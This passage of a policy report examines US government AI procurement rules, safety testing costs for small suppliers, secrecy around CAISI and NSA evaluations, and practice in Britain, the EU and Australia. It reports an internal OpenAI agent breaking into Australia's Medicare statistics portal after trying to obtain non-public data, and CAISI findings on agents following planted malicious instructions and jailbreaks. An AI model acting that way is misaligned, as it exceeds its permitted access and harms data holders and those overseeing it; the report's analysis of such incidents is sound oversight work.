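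The Department of Defense's October 2026 guidance on "unbiased" AI has drawn similar criticism. Lyskawa reports concern that its broad language could deter smaller, nontraditional contractors, which have done little defence work before. Each office can adjust its demands, which should make simple contracts cheaper to bid for, but a small firm that wants to sell to several offices may have to prepare for the most demanding one. The criticism was a prediction about who would bid, since it appeared only weeks after the guidance.

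### What large developers gain

A large developer can spread the cost of an evaluation over all its customers. If it spends $2 million testing a model that earns $10 billion a year, the test costs 0.02% of revenue, and the developer can reuse the results in a government bid, a sale to a bank and the model card.

Large developers also meet the testers earlier. Staff at the five companies with known CAISI agreements can learn how the evaluators work before an agency adopts a similar test, while a small developer may not see the method until it affects a sale. The Orange Book suggests that such contact gives companies less control than they expect, but knowing what evaluators want helps even a company that can't change it.

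Large developers can also sell to the government for almost nothing. In August 2025 GSA announced that OpenAI would provide ChatGPT Enterprise to federal agencies for a year at $1 per agency. Anthropic offered Claude to all three branches of government for $1, and Google priced its government version of Gemini at 47 cents per agency. In September xAI offered Grok for 42 cents per agency for 18 months.

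At these prices, the contract does not cover even a developer's paperwork costs. The developer accepts the loss to get officials used to its product, hoping that agencies will later renew at a normal price. A small company selling its own general chatbot can hardly afford to do the same, however good its product is. Taxpayers benefit while the offer lasts, and agencies can try several models cheaply before committing. Competition would suffer later if agencies had built their work around a model and found it too expensive to leave.

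Strict conditions do not always favour the largest companies. Baker Botts argued that the March draft could make selling through GSA uneconomic for developers that earn only a fraction of their revenue from government, leaving agencies with smaller and less capable suppliers. Microsoft warned that the June draft could require re-engineering and might deter commercial sales to the government, according to FedScoop's *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*. Mid-sized firms may be the most likely to accept a burdensome clause, because they are big enough to afford lawyers and depend enough on federal work to need the contract.

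### The charge that incumbents want these rules

Critics of AI regulation often suspect that large developers support safety rules because their rivals cannot afford to comply. In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser at the time, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and of damaging start-ups. He was talking about state laws, but the suspicion applies equally to conditions on government purchases. Dario Amodei replied that start-ups are among Anthropic's most important customers, and noted that the California law Anthropic had supported exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue.

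Large developers do have something to gain from such rules, but the dispute over GSA's clause does not fit well with the accusation that they support them to keep out small rivals. FedScoop reports that Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the June draft altogether, while Nvidia and Microsoft objected to major parts of it. If large developers saw the paperwork as a useful barrier, at least some of them would probably have defended it. Like most companies, they may favor rules in general but oppose those that apply to them.

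The developers' best argument is that they train the models that carry the risks. Very few companies can build a model that finds serious security flaws in software or gives expert help with dangerous chemistry. If only such models were tested, nearly all the cost would fall on companies that can afford it, and a firm selling a tool to search maintenance records would not have to take the test.

This argument is convincing for tests of dangerous capabilities but much less so for the contracts' other requirements. OMB's neutrality rules and the Energy Department's bias tests apply even to weak models, so they also cover small suppliers whose products could hardly help anyone build a weapon. The paperwork for these requirements is therefore a greater concern for small firms than CAISI's chemistry questions.

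The reply also gets weaker as powerful models become cheaper to obtain. A start-up can download an open-weight model, train it further for a modest sum and sell a quite capable model. If the start-up has little money but its model poses a real risk, a government has to choose between waiving the safety evaluation and helping to pay for it.

### Integrators and models they do not control

Most small AI suppliers are integrators, which build products on other companies' models. Under the final GSA clause, an integrator that holds the contract is responsible for the whole product. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), the contractor must use its best efforts to check subcontractors when choosing and overseeing them, and must show its compliance through contract terms, subcontractors' statements and records of its own checks. It must also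 provide technical help when compliance depends on how the agency configures the model.

Palantir, a very large integrator, told GSA it was "irrational" to hold a platform provider responsible for models it does not control. FedScoop also quotes a contractors' association, the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, which said integrators generally cannot guarantee a model's neutrality or stop its developer's staff from reviewing content. They also can't force a developer to reveal the intermediate steps a model takes. These objections are fair, because an integrator using a model through an online connection sees its inputs and outputs but often very little in between.

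The government still needs to hold the integrator responsible for the product, because the integrator chose the model, connected it to the agency's files and decided which actions it may take without human approval. The integrator can also switch models, add a filter and test the finished product on realistic work. If only the developer were responsible, an integrator would have little reason to avoid a cheap, unreliable model.

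A sensible division would make the developer responsible for what the model can do and the integrator for how the product behaves. In the benefits agency's case, the developer would provide evidence on whether the model can help with dangerous chemistry, and the integrator would show that the system summarises medical files correctly and does not send them to the wrong person. GSA's clause does not divide safety testing this way, so an integrator still needs information from the developer.

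Palantir can at least bargain with a developer for that information, but the 200-person firm in Baker Botts' example lacks the leverage to do so. Baker Botts adds that a whistleblower would sue the company that holds the contract rather than the one that controls the technology. The final clause's "best efforts" standard helps a small firm, because it can try hard to get the information, be refused, and keep a record of having asked. A developer could help more by publishing a standard package of test results for all its integrators, which would cost little to produce.

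### Open models in the final GSA clause

Open models let small suppliers avoid depending on a large developer's terms. A supplier can run the model on servers it chooses, adapt it to a narrow job, and keep the same version for as long as it likes. How GSA treats these models therefore affects whether small firms can compete.

The March draft would have banned AI components made or controlled by non-US entities. Mondaq reports that GSA dropped the ban in the June draft, but still required contractors to ensure that foreign-developed components introduced no security risk or foreign control. ACT called this unrealistic, because people all over the world contribute to open-source software and a small firm cannot investigate them. It noted that the government pays $5,410 for a Top Secret background investigation of one person. At that rate, a supplier that earns $500,000 a year from government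 would spend more than all of that revenue investigating 100 contributors.

ACT and the government contractors' association PSC (2026) also objected that the draft expected suppliers to pass duties on to open-weight developers. Those developers usually publish models "as is", without promising anything to anyone, and may not know that a government supplier has downloaded one. ACT feared that some would stop publishing, leaving suppliers more dependent on a few large closed models.

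The final clause distinguishes three kinds of open product, as Wiley and FedScoop describe:

| Kind | What the public can get | Must the contractor pass on the foreign-control terms? |
|---|---|---|
| Fully open model | Architecture, parameters, code, and the training and test data | No |
| Open-weight model | Parameters, but not the training code and data | Yes, where the flow-down duty applies |
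| Open-LLM component | Source code that anyone may use, study, change and share | No |

The distinction makes some sense, because outsiders can search public training data for material planted to make the model misbehave, which is much harder to find from the parameters alone. But few developers publish everything. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, does so for its OLMo models, while Meta's Llama and DeepSeek's models are open-weight. The exception leaves out many of the models that a small supplier would most want to use.

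The practical effect is smaller than the table suggests, because the flow-down duty covers only subcontractors that handle government data. If a small firm downloads an open-weight model, trains it on medical vocabulary and runs it in a cloud provider's data centre, the original developer never sees the agency's files. The firm therefore apparently has no duty to pass any requirements on to the developer. The cloud provider handles the files and may well be covered. If the firm instead sends the files to the developer's online service, the developer is covered like any other subcontractor.

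The firm still has its own duties in both cases. MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports that contractors must use systems developed and run in the United States as much as possible. They must also check and disclose whether anyone has modified the model to meet a foreign government's request or requirements. A small firm may find this hard to establish for an open-weight model from abroad, since it can't see how the developer trained the model.

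If a government test finds that the open-weight model a small supplier has built on explains dangerous procedures too readily, the model's developer has no contract or duty that requires it to fix the problem. The supplier has to add filters or retrain the model itself. But it has full access to the parameters and can give them to evaluators without asking permission, which an integrator using a closed model cannot do.

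White House officials said in August 2026 that the government would review only closed models for security risks, though this could change, according to FedScoop. For now, open-weight developers avoid the delay and cost of the voluntary review. But an agency that bought only reviewed models would exclude every open-weight model and the small suppliers that build on them. The agency could prevent this by also accepting CAISI's own evaluations of published models.

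A single safety test of a popular open-weight model could serve everyone who builds on it, which would suit small suppliers well. Each supplier would still need a shorter test of its own version, since further training can weaken a model's refusals, even unintentionally.

### Possible remedies

#### Size thresholds

A government could exempt small companies or small contracts. This would remove the fixed cost for the suppliers it burdens most, such as one with $500,000 in sales. But a threshold based on contract value would also have exempted ChatGPT at $1 per agency. S. 5601, the Senate bill on AI suppliers, has the same gap because it covers only companies that hold or seek defence AI contracts worth at least $100 million in total.

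A threshold based on company size would avoid that mistake, but it would miss a small developer with a dangerous model. It could also discourage a firm just below the limit from taking another contract. ACT prefers to base the rules on how much government data a model will process and how sensitive the data are. That works well for protecting data but would be the wrong measure for safety evaluation, because a model can guide someone through a chemical synthesis without ever having processed government data.

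Capability tests are meant to detect risks that come from the model, so the threshold for requiring them should depend on the model. The FRONTIER Act bases its threshold on the amount of computing used in training. Small integrators would then not need to repeat a capability test that the developer had already completed. They would still have to do the rest of the paperwork, but a separate exemption from that based on company size would be reasonable.

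#### Publicly funded testing

If the government pays for the test, a small developer with a powerful model can afford to take it. The US government already does this to some extent. CAISI does not appear to charge developers, and GSA has offered agencies free use of USAi to compare models. GovWin's *The Latest Federal AI Developments Impacting Contractors* (2026) reports that 15 agencies were piloting the platform, that others were waiting to join, and that GSA planned to start charging for it in fiscal year 2027. Agencies would pay the charge, but a small agency might respond by testing fewer products, and it would probably drop the less familiar ones first.

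Public funding doesn't solve the shortage of evaluators. CAISI's budget allows at most roughly $440,000 per evaluation, and at that cost testing 100 more models would take $44 million, more than four times the budget. Models would therefore have to be tested in some order. On safety grounds the most capable should go first, and those mostly belong to large developers, so a small firm offered a free test could still lose the contract while waiting for it. The firm would also have to pay for its own staff time, though the technical help for small businesses that ACT requests along with the clause would cover some of that.

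#### One test accepted by many agencies

If ten agencies each demand a separate evaluation that costs the supplier $200,000, the supplier would save $1.8 million if all ten accepted the same one. FedRAMP is based on this kind of reuse, and the final GSA clause allows it for some of the paperwork. Mondaq reports that a supplier can use a FedRAMP incident report instead of writing another for GSA, if the FedRAMP report contains substantially the same information and the contracting officer receives it at the same time. A contractor can also use existing FedRAMP and audit documents as evidence that it has checked its subcontractors.

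Even when agencies accept each other's test results, the cost of the first test is still a barrier. For a supplier with $500,000 in annual government sales, a $200,000 test takes 40% of that revenue, so sharing results works best when combined with public funding for testing. FedRAMP also shows that a single approval process can develop a backlog.

Shared acceptance also carries a safety risk. If the common test misses a weakness, all ten agencies miss it. Agencies can share the results of a capability test more easily than those of a reliability test, because a model's knowledge of nerve agents is the same everywhere, but a system that summarises medical files well may be poor at reading tax records. The practical solution is to evaluate the model's dangerous capabilities once for all the agencies, then run a short test of each agency's own use.

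#### Buying from several suppliers

An agency that buys from several companies can drop one that fails a test and keep working. GovWin says the Department of Defense's agreements with eight companies for its classified networks prevent lock-in and give integrators a chance to connect the different systems. The eight include one start-up, Reflection, and some of the largest companies in the world, so dividing the work does not by itself bring in small firms. An agency would have to reserve part of the work for them.

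Dividing the work among several suppliers also makes the fixed cost of testing a larger share of each one's sales. If one supplier spends $2 million on testing to win $200 million in sales, testing takes 1% of its sales. If eight suppliers split those sales equally and each spends $2 million on its own tests, the share rises to 8%. The government will probably pay for much of this testing through higher prices, though competition may save it more than the tests cost.

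The agency also has to check whose models it is buying. If five small integrators all build on the same model, a flaw in that model affects all five at once, even if they look like independent suppliers.

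## What the public learns from tests done for government buyers

Government tests of AI models could help many people besides the officials who order them. A hospital, for instance, could avoid a model that evaluators had found easy to misuse. But the US public learns little beyond what developers publish about themselves. This secrecy also weakens purchase conditions, because a developer may lose only one customer over a bad result but could lose many if the result were public.

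### Who sees what

The table shows who normally saw each kind of information in early December 2026. "On request" means a congressional committee can ask for it, though the agency may resist or answer only in a classified briefing.

| Item | Developer | Testing body | Buying agency | Other agencies | Congress | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI's results before release | Yes | Yes | If CAISI shares them | If their evaluators take part | On request | Only if the developer discloses them |
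| NSA's assessment of cyber capabilities | If the government thinks it appropriate | Yes | Cleared staff, if the NSA shares it | Those the NSA consults | On request | No |
| Results of an agency's own tests | If the agency shares them | The agency is the tester | Yes | If the agency shares them | On request | Rarely |
| Test questions | Usually not | Yes | Its own | If the tester shares them | On request | Only from published benchmarks |
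| Contract terms | All if it signed the contract, otherwise those passed down to it | If the agency shares them | Yes | Standard terms | On request | Standard clauses, few negotiated terms |
| Model documentation | Yes | Public model card and whatever the developer adds | Public model card and whatever it asks for | Public model card | Public model card | Public model card |
| Incident notices | Its own | If the agency passes them on | Yes, where the contract requires them | If the agency passes them on | On request | Rarely |

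Many of these entries depend on an official deciding to share something. Suppose CAISI finds that a model explains a dangerous synthesis when the user asks in an uncommon language. CAISI tells the developer, which adds a filter. A month later the benefits agency buys the same model through a reseller that still sells the version without the filter. Nobody has a clear duty to warn the agency, and a hospital that buys the model is even less likely to find out.

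CAISI's work with GSA might close part of this gap inside government, since the two plan to produce guidelines and checklists for other agencies. But GSA did not answer when FedScoop asked whether it would make its assessments public.

### What keeps the information closed

#### Classification and nondisclosure

Executive Order 14409 classifies the government's cyber benchmark, so the public cannot see the questions or the score that counts as dangerous. CAISI will also do some of its testing in classified environments, according to Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026). Officials would normally have to review those findings before releasing them.

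The order also makes testing and access subject to "confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider-risk, and intellectual-property protection, use, and nondisclosure requirements", as quoted in CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*. Developers have good reason to want these requirements, because evaluators may handle an unreleased model with its safeguards off and later work for a competitor. The wording could also cover the test results, and the framework that might settle whether it does is secret.

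#### Trade secrets and bids

Federal officials can face criminal charges for disclosing a company's trade secrets without authority. The Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request records from a federal agency, also has an exemption for confidential commercial information. In 2019 the Supreme Court made this exemption easier to use by ruling that an agency does not have to show that disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm. Broadly, information qualifies if the company keeps it private and gave it to the government on the understanding that it would stay private.

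An agency may not release a company's bid under the Act unless the contract incorporates it. If a developer attaches unpublished safety tests to its bid, the public can't obtain them, even after the developer wins, unless they become part of the contract. M-26-04 entitles agencies to certain documents about a model but does not require them to publish any.

#### Prototype agreements

The public can read few of the terms in the Department of Defense's prototype agreements. The law also lets the department withhold a company's proposal and confidential technical information for five years after receiving them. A frontier model will probably be obsolete long before then.

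#### A test of freedom-of-information law

On 7 August 2026, the nonprofit Protect Democracy asked for records on the order's testing framework, and it sued on 1 September. It complained of a "secret de facto regulatory regime" (Berg, 2026, *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*). The two sides agreed in September to narrow the request, but the administration still declined to release the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

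On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director, answering for four government bodies, claimed exemptions for all 30 records it had found, a total of 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) lists them:

| Records | Pages | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| The voluntary framework, dated 31 July | 7 | National security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, and privileged internal advice |
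| A draft of the executive order, dated 24 May | 7 | Privileged internal advice |
| 28 emails and letters telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access, dated 25 June to 17 September | 46 | National security, the 2015 law, and confidential commercial information |

Even this list shows that officials were approving partners by 25 June, five weeks before the date on the framework. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at about the time of these approvals, but the list does not name the models or companies involved.

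The national security claim is hard to reconcile with an earlier White House statement, because the exemption covers only information that the government has properly classified. When reporters asked about the framework, a White House spokesperson said that just because things are unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. The spokesperson may have meant other material, or the framework may mix classified and unclassified passages. An agency normally has to release the unclassified parts of a mixed document, but the cyber director's office said it could not reasonably separate any. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these claims by early November.

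The office withheld the partners' names partly because they came from developers' confidential customer lists. That is a fair reason to withhold the names, but it would not justify hiding the criteria for choosing the partners. Writing for Protect Democracy, Allen (2026) argues in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the executive branch now chooses which companies may release models and which customers get them. The first claim is overstated because developers can decline to join the framework, but the 28 messages support the second, at least for early access.

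### What CAISI has published

CAISI used to publish some of its findings. In late 2024, under its old name, it and UK AISI reported on their pre-release tests of two American models, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The reports covered the models' abilities in biology, cyber attack and software development.

In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, with four American models for comparison. It found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as the American ones to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. When evaluators used a common jailbreak, that model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also measured how often the models repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives, which tests neutrality, not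 safety.

The same month, the public learned from OpenAI, an American developer, that CAISI had found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent. Combined with a hijacking technique, the flaws could have let an attacker take over the computer session the agent was using. OpenAI said it had fixed them within one business day.

CAISI has given a detailed account of the weaknesses of Chinese models, while much of what it learns about American models under its agreements stays private. Few of its assessments up to May 2026 led to a public report. The difference is partly documented policy. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that CAISI publish, where appropriate, evaluations of whether Chinese models censor answers or repeat Chinese Communist Party talking points. The secrecy about American models is a pattern in what CAISI has released, and no published policy calls for it.

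An innocent explanation for the pattern is that CAISI can test DeepSeek's open-weight models without the company's cooperation, so it has no confidentiality agreement to honour, whereas an American developer can withdraw from a voluntary agreement if it dislikes what CAISI publishes. A less flattering explanation, which could also be true, is that the administration wants American models to look better than their Chinese rivals.

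In June 2026, administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing model assessments while agencies carried out Executive Order 14409, according to a *Wall Street Journal* story that Hindustan Times carried as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The story relies on unnamed sources, who said CAISI was still testing models internally. If the halt was meant to last only until the framework was ready, it should have ended in August. But ABC News reported in November that CAISI had stopped publishing its research, and that Congress had begun in August to ask why.

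Private partners can still publish some work, as Scale did with DualChem. Developers can also tell the public what government evaluators found. But Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that OpenAI's document on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities that UK AISI discovered and none that CAISI discovered. CAISI may have found nothing worth listing, or the developers may have left out its findings at its request.

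### The notice that disappeared

The Commerce Department also withdrew a notice it had posted on 5 May 2026 about CAISI's agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. By 11 May the link led to an error message, and later to CAISI's general website, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*. Neither the department nor the White House immediately explained why.

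The *Wall Street Journal*'s sources said in June that White House officials had told CAISI to remove the notice. The sources linked the removal to the executive order, which officials were still drafting in May. The administration may not have wanted to advertise one testing arrangement while it was designing another. The government was also divided over who should control testing.

The deletion shows a weakness of voluntary disclosure. No known rule required the department to keep the notice online, so officials could remove it without explanation. The public lost little information, because journalists had already reported the agreements, and the deletion is not evidence that the companies stopped cooperating.

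### The arguments for and against secrecy

Keeping the test questions secret is easy to defend, since developers could train their models on published ones. Published questions about weapons could also help someone learn to build a weapon.

Publishing detailed results carries different risks. If CAISI publicly reported that a certain model was unusually good at breaking into the software that controls water pumps, an attacker would know which model to use. If it described a trick that defeats a model's safeguards, people could use it before the developer fixed the flaw. Developers might also stop sharing unreleased models if evaluators exposed their secrets. These risks are greatest before release and usually shrink after the developer fixes the problem.

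Secrecy also keeps outsiders from checking whether a test was any good. Evaluators might ask ambiguous questions, mark correct answers wrong or test a version of the model that nobody will use. Other researchers could catch such mistakes in a published study. The *Wall Street Journal* notes that CAISI, as a civilian agency, had been able to share findings with the public and researchers, and that analysts doubt this will continue if security agencies gain more control.

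ABC News compares AI testing with car safety testing. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crash-tests cars and publishes the results, so buyers can compare models and manufacturers can see how they were judged. The comparison works well for reliability, such as how often a model garbles a medical file, but less well for dangerous capabilities, because those results, unlike crash-test results, could help someone cause harm.

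Some members of Congress share the worry about retaliation and favouritism raised by Cato and the Center for American Progress. Outsiders cannot check for either while the process is secret. Democratic senator Mark Warner told CyberScoop he would watch for attempts to use the testing partnerships to pressure companies into changing products or terms of service for partisan ends. *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that two Democratic senators asked administration officials in October about industry influence on the framework. None of this establishes that officials have abused the process.

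Secrecy can even obscure why a model wasn't tested. David Sacks, then a White House adviser, wrote in June that the order was meant only for models with a major jump in cyber capabilities, not for every new version. If a hospital learns that a model didn't go through the review, it can't tell whether the model was too weak to qualify, officials considered it a minor update, or the developer declined.

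In August, five Democratic senators warned that customers might turn to Chinese models if a "black-box" government process could suddenly interrupt access to American ones, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. They did not estimate how many would switch, but a company deciding whether to build a product on an American model would reasonably want to know what could make that model unavailable.

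### Proposals for publishing more

#### Independent assessors and published criteria

One proposal would keep the cyber test classified but have outside experts check it. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Iris Liu objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody independent is in a position to catch errors. She suggests two changes:

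1. The Department of Defense would appoint federally funded research centres as assessors. These are outside organisations, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, that work for the government under long-term contracts. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision.
2. NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners, after consulting the NSA and the civilian cyber defence agency CISA. The criteria would describe the function a partner performs.

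The research centres already have secure buildings and suitable staff. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers they would assess. Liu accepts that adding another assessor would take time and resources but considers this manageable.

The centres would be less independent of the government. All four that Liu names work with the agencies that run the benchmark, and the NSA sponsors the one at the Institute for Defense Analyses. The centres could probably catch a badly designed question, but might be slower to challenge a politically convenient decision. The public would still not see the results unless the assessors published a summary.

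The criteria for trusted partners would be easier to publish and would help more people. They might admit companies that run part of the electricity grid and can repair a software flaw within a week. Attackers would learn very little from a rule like that. A rural power company could use it to see whether it qualified, and could complain if officials rejected it while admitting a less suitable firm.

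#### Summaries of decisions

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) proposes a written record for each important decision about an AI system. A supervisor would read the whole record, while the public would get a summary stating that the record exists, who made the decision, whether anyone challenged it and what happened afterwards. Officials could classify the record's contents but never its existence, and would have to give a reason and a time limit for anything they left out.

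The benefits agency's summary might state that a named official approved a model in March, that CAISI had tested it, that one evaluator objected and that the supplier added a filter in response. The agency could publish all this without revealing any test questions. As Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge, such a record makes somebody answerable, but it produces accountability only if it can lead to a correction or a penalty.

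#### Aggregate results

CAISI could also publish yearly totals, such as how many models it tested, how many had serious weaknesses and how many developers fixed them before release. Readers would learn whether testing changes anything, and no single developer would have to reveal its results.

Publishing totals keeps each developer's results private only if each total covers enough models. CAISI completes about two evaluations a month. If only one developer released a model in March, that month's total would expose its result. A yearly total would be safer, but it would arrive too late for many buyers and could not help them choose between models.

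#### Reports to Congress

Congress can receive information that the public cannot. The five senators asked for an unclassified answer with a classified annex if necessary, which would separate the rules from the sensitive details. If officials attached a similar annex to every annual report, committees could check the summary against the evidence. They would need staff with security clearances who understand AI testing, and members could not publicly correct a misleading summary by quoting the annex.

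Legislation could also require developers to publish more themselves. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) describes a draft bill by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, who introduced the FRONTIER Act the following month. The draft would require the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks, so the public could see what they had promised to do. They would also have to undergo outside audits twice a year and report critical incidents to federal regulators. Penalties would be up to $1 million a day.

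#### Publication as a purchase condition

An agency could make some results public without waiting for Congress. It could state in its solicitation that it will publish a one-page summary of each safety evaluation 90 days after the test, leaving out the test questions and any flaw the developer has not yet fixed. Suppliers would know this before bidding, so they could not easily claim later that they had expected the summary to stay confidential. The agency still could not publish classified information, but most tests by civilian agencies don't need classified material.

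Such a term would make testing less attractive to a developer that expects to do badly, and some might decline to bid. A developer that does well could show the result to a hospital or a bank. OpenAI's disclosure about ChatGPT Agent in 2025 suggests that developers can accept publication when they have fixed the problem first.

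## Purchasing and testing in Britain, the European Union, Australia and US states

There is no public sign that Britain, the European Union, Australia or California requires AI models to be tested for dangerous capabilities before public bodies buy them. Where these governments want frontier models tested, they rely on voluntary agreements or on laws that bind developers whether or not they sell to government.

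| Government | Must a model pass through a safety evaluation before the state buys it? | Does a law require one anyway? |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | No general condition; the Ministry of Defence tests systems for its own uses | No |
| European Union | No; buyers can add terms on reliability | Yes, for the most capable models; the developer runs it and the EU's AI Office can run its own |
| Australia | No | Planned for 2027, with the evaluator still undecided |
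| California | No; suppliers may have to certify certain policies | No, though large developers must publish safety frameworks |
| Illinois | No known condition | The state requires audits of developers |

### Britain

UK AISI, the British body that tests frontier models, relies on developers to give it access voluntarily. The government has also signed memoranda of understanding with individual developers, including Anthropic in February 2025, OpenAI in July 2025 and Google DeepMind in December 2025. These cover both cooperation with UK AISI and the use of the developer's technology in public services, so a developer might suspect that ending the cooperation would hurt its chances of supplying those services. But the memoranda are not legally binding, and they leave purchases to separate processes.

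Britain has no law that fills the gap. Prabhakar and colleagues note that it relies on its existing sector regulators, none of which is responsible for examining a frontier model before release.

The UK government's AI Playbook, published in February 2025, tells departments to involve their commercial staff early, test systems before and after launch, and keep meaningful human control. It does not make a UK AISI evaluation a condition of purchase. Central departments must publish a record of each significant algorithmic tool they use, including how it works and its risks. A department could easily mention a UK AISI result in that record.

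No known British contract refers to such a result. One obstacle is that UK AISI does not certify models as safe, so a developer could not obtain a "pass" to satisfy a contract. A department could still require the developer to have given UK AISI access before release, whatever the evaluators found.

Many purchases give buyers little chance to impose even that. Good Law Project's *Public bodies hand out AI deals for £500m without competition* (2026) reports that British public bodies have signed more than 280 AI deals without any competitive process since Labour came to power in July 2024. The deals were worth more than £500 million in total, an average of about £1.8 million each. Good Law Project is a campaign group, and its figures come from Sell to State, a firm that tracks public contracts. A body that buys this way can still write a test into the contract, but it can't threaten to choose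 another bidder.

The Ministry of Defence has stricter rules, set out in *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (JSP 936), which it published in November 2024. Defence organisations must name a senior officer responsible for AI, assess the ethical risks of each project and test systems for the conditions in which staff will use them. Riskier projects need approval at a more senior level. The directive binds the ministry's own teams, so they have to write what they need from a supplier into the supplier's contract.

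Like the American mission benchmarks, these tests concern the model's intended use rather than dangerous capabilities. If the army bought a model to plan supply convoys, staff following JSP 936 would ask whether its routes were reliable and whether an officer could overrule them.

### The European Union

In the European Union, a city that buys a chatbot doesn't have to negotiate for an evaluation of the underlying model, because the AI Act already requires one. The Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold.

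The developer of such a model must evaluate it with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, and reduce the systemic risks it finds. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties began to apply in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. A voluntary code of practice describes how developers can comply. Developers who follow it generally also have to bring in independent outside evaluators, with exceptions such as when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe.

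Developers therefore do most of the testing themselves, as they do for the model cards that US agencies collect. But the Commission's AI Office can demand documents and run its own evaluation if they are not enough. The Commission can ultimately restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market, and can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. On a turnover of $65 billion, the maximum fine would be almost $2 billion, about ten times the ceiling of the defence agreement that Anthropic lost in the United States.

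The EU AI Act also helps integrators by requiring developers of general-purpose models to give them documentation, with some exceptions for open-source models. A small European firm selling to a hospital is therefore legally entitled to information that a similar American firm would have to ask the developer to share voluntarily. But neither the European firm nor the hospital has a right to see the full results of the developer's weapons-related tests.

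#### Model clauses for public buyers

European buyers can use the EU's voluntary model contractual clauses for buying AI, which were last updated in March 2025. An expert community supported by the Commission wrote a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others. Buyers attach the clauses to their main contract, which still has to settle matters such as price and liability.

The full version follows the Act's rules for high-risk systems. A hospital buying software to rank emergency patients could use this version to audit the supplier and to require risk management, technical documentation, human oversight and suitable accuracy. These terms mostly concern whether the finished system works reliably, while the Act covers dangerous capabilities in the underlying model.

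The clauses have become more useful since the EU postponed some of the duties they copy. A 2026 regulation revised the schedule for several high-risk obligations, according to Prabhakar and colleagues, and the new dates are December 2027 and August 2028, according to National Law Review. Until then, a hospital that wants those protections has to ask for them in its contract.

#### Military purchases

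The Act does not apply to AI systems that a supplier provides, or a government uses, exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. This exemption matters less for an ordinary frontier model, because a developer that also sells the model to the public must still evaluate it. But if the developer trains a special version to select targets and supplies it only to a defence ministry, the ministry cannot rely on the Act to ensure that version is evaluated.

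Each defence ministry therefore has to set its own terms for such systems. A small country's ministry may have neither the evaluators to test a targeting model nor enough business to persuade a large developer to cooperate. Several ministries could buy together and share the testing, but they would first have to agree on what they want the model to do.

### Australia and the Medicare portal

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of a public model. The agent had first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health body. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, and Prime Minister Anthony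 Albanese called the harm to privacy minor.

OpenAI's security staff had documented the incident by 12 August, but the company did not tell the government until 10 September. It emailed an address that the public uses to report security flaws at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. Nobody at the agency noticed the email for almost 36 hours, and the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear of the incident for nine days. Albanese made it public later that month.

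A purchase condition would probably not have prevented any of this. No published account describes the agent as bought by Services Australia or working for the Australian government. Even if the agency had been an OpenAI customer, its contract would normally have covered the product it used and the data it supplied, not an experiment inside the company. GSA's 72-hour reporting rule has the same limit.

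#### New duties by law

The government responded by planning a law. On 10 November, Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a review he had commissioned in September. According to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026), a new regulator will enforce safety and security standards on all frontier companies operating in Australia. Companies will have to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security controls during development, and report incidents quickly. The government plans to introduce the bill in 2027.

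Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) adds that companies may have to publish their safety frameworks. The review is less firm than the announcement, since it recommends only that the government "consider" compulsory reporting and explore a criminal offence for developers that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent a model's harmful conduct. The government has not published the review's findings, so outsiders can't see what convinced the reviewers.

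It is also unclear who would evaluate the models. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* describes a regulator that can evaluate models itself, while CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* reports only that companies must open their models for evaluation. If the duty is loosely written, a developer could satisfy it by hiring a friendly private tester.

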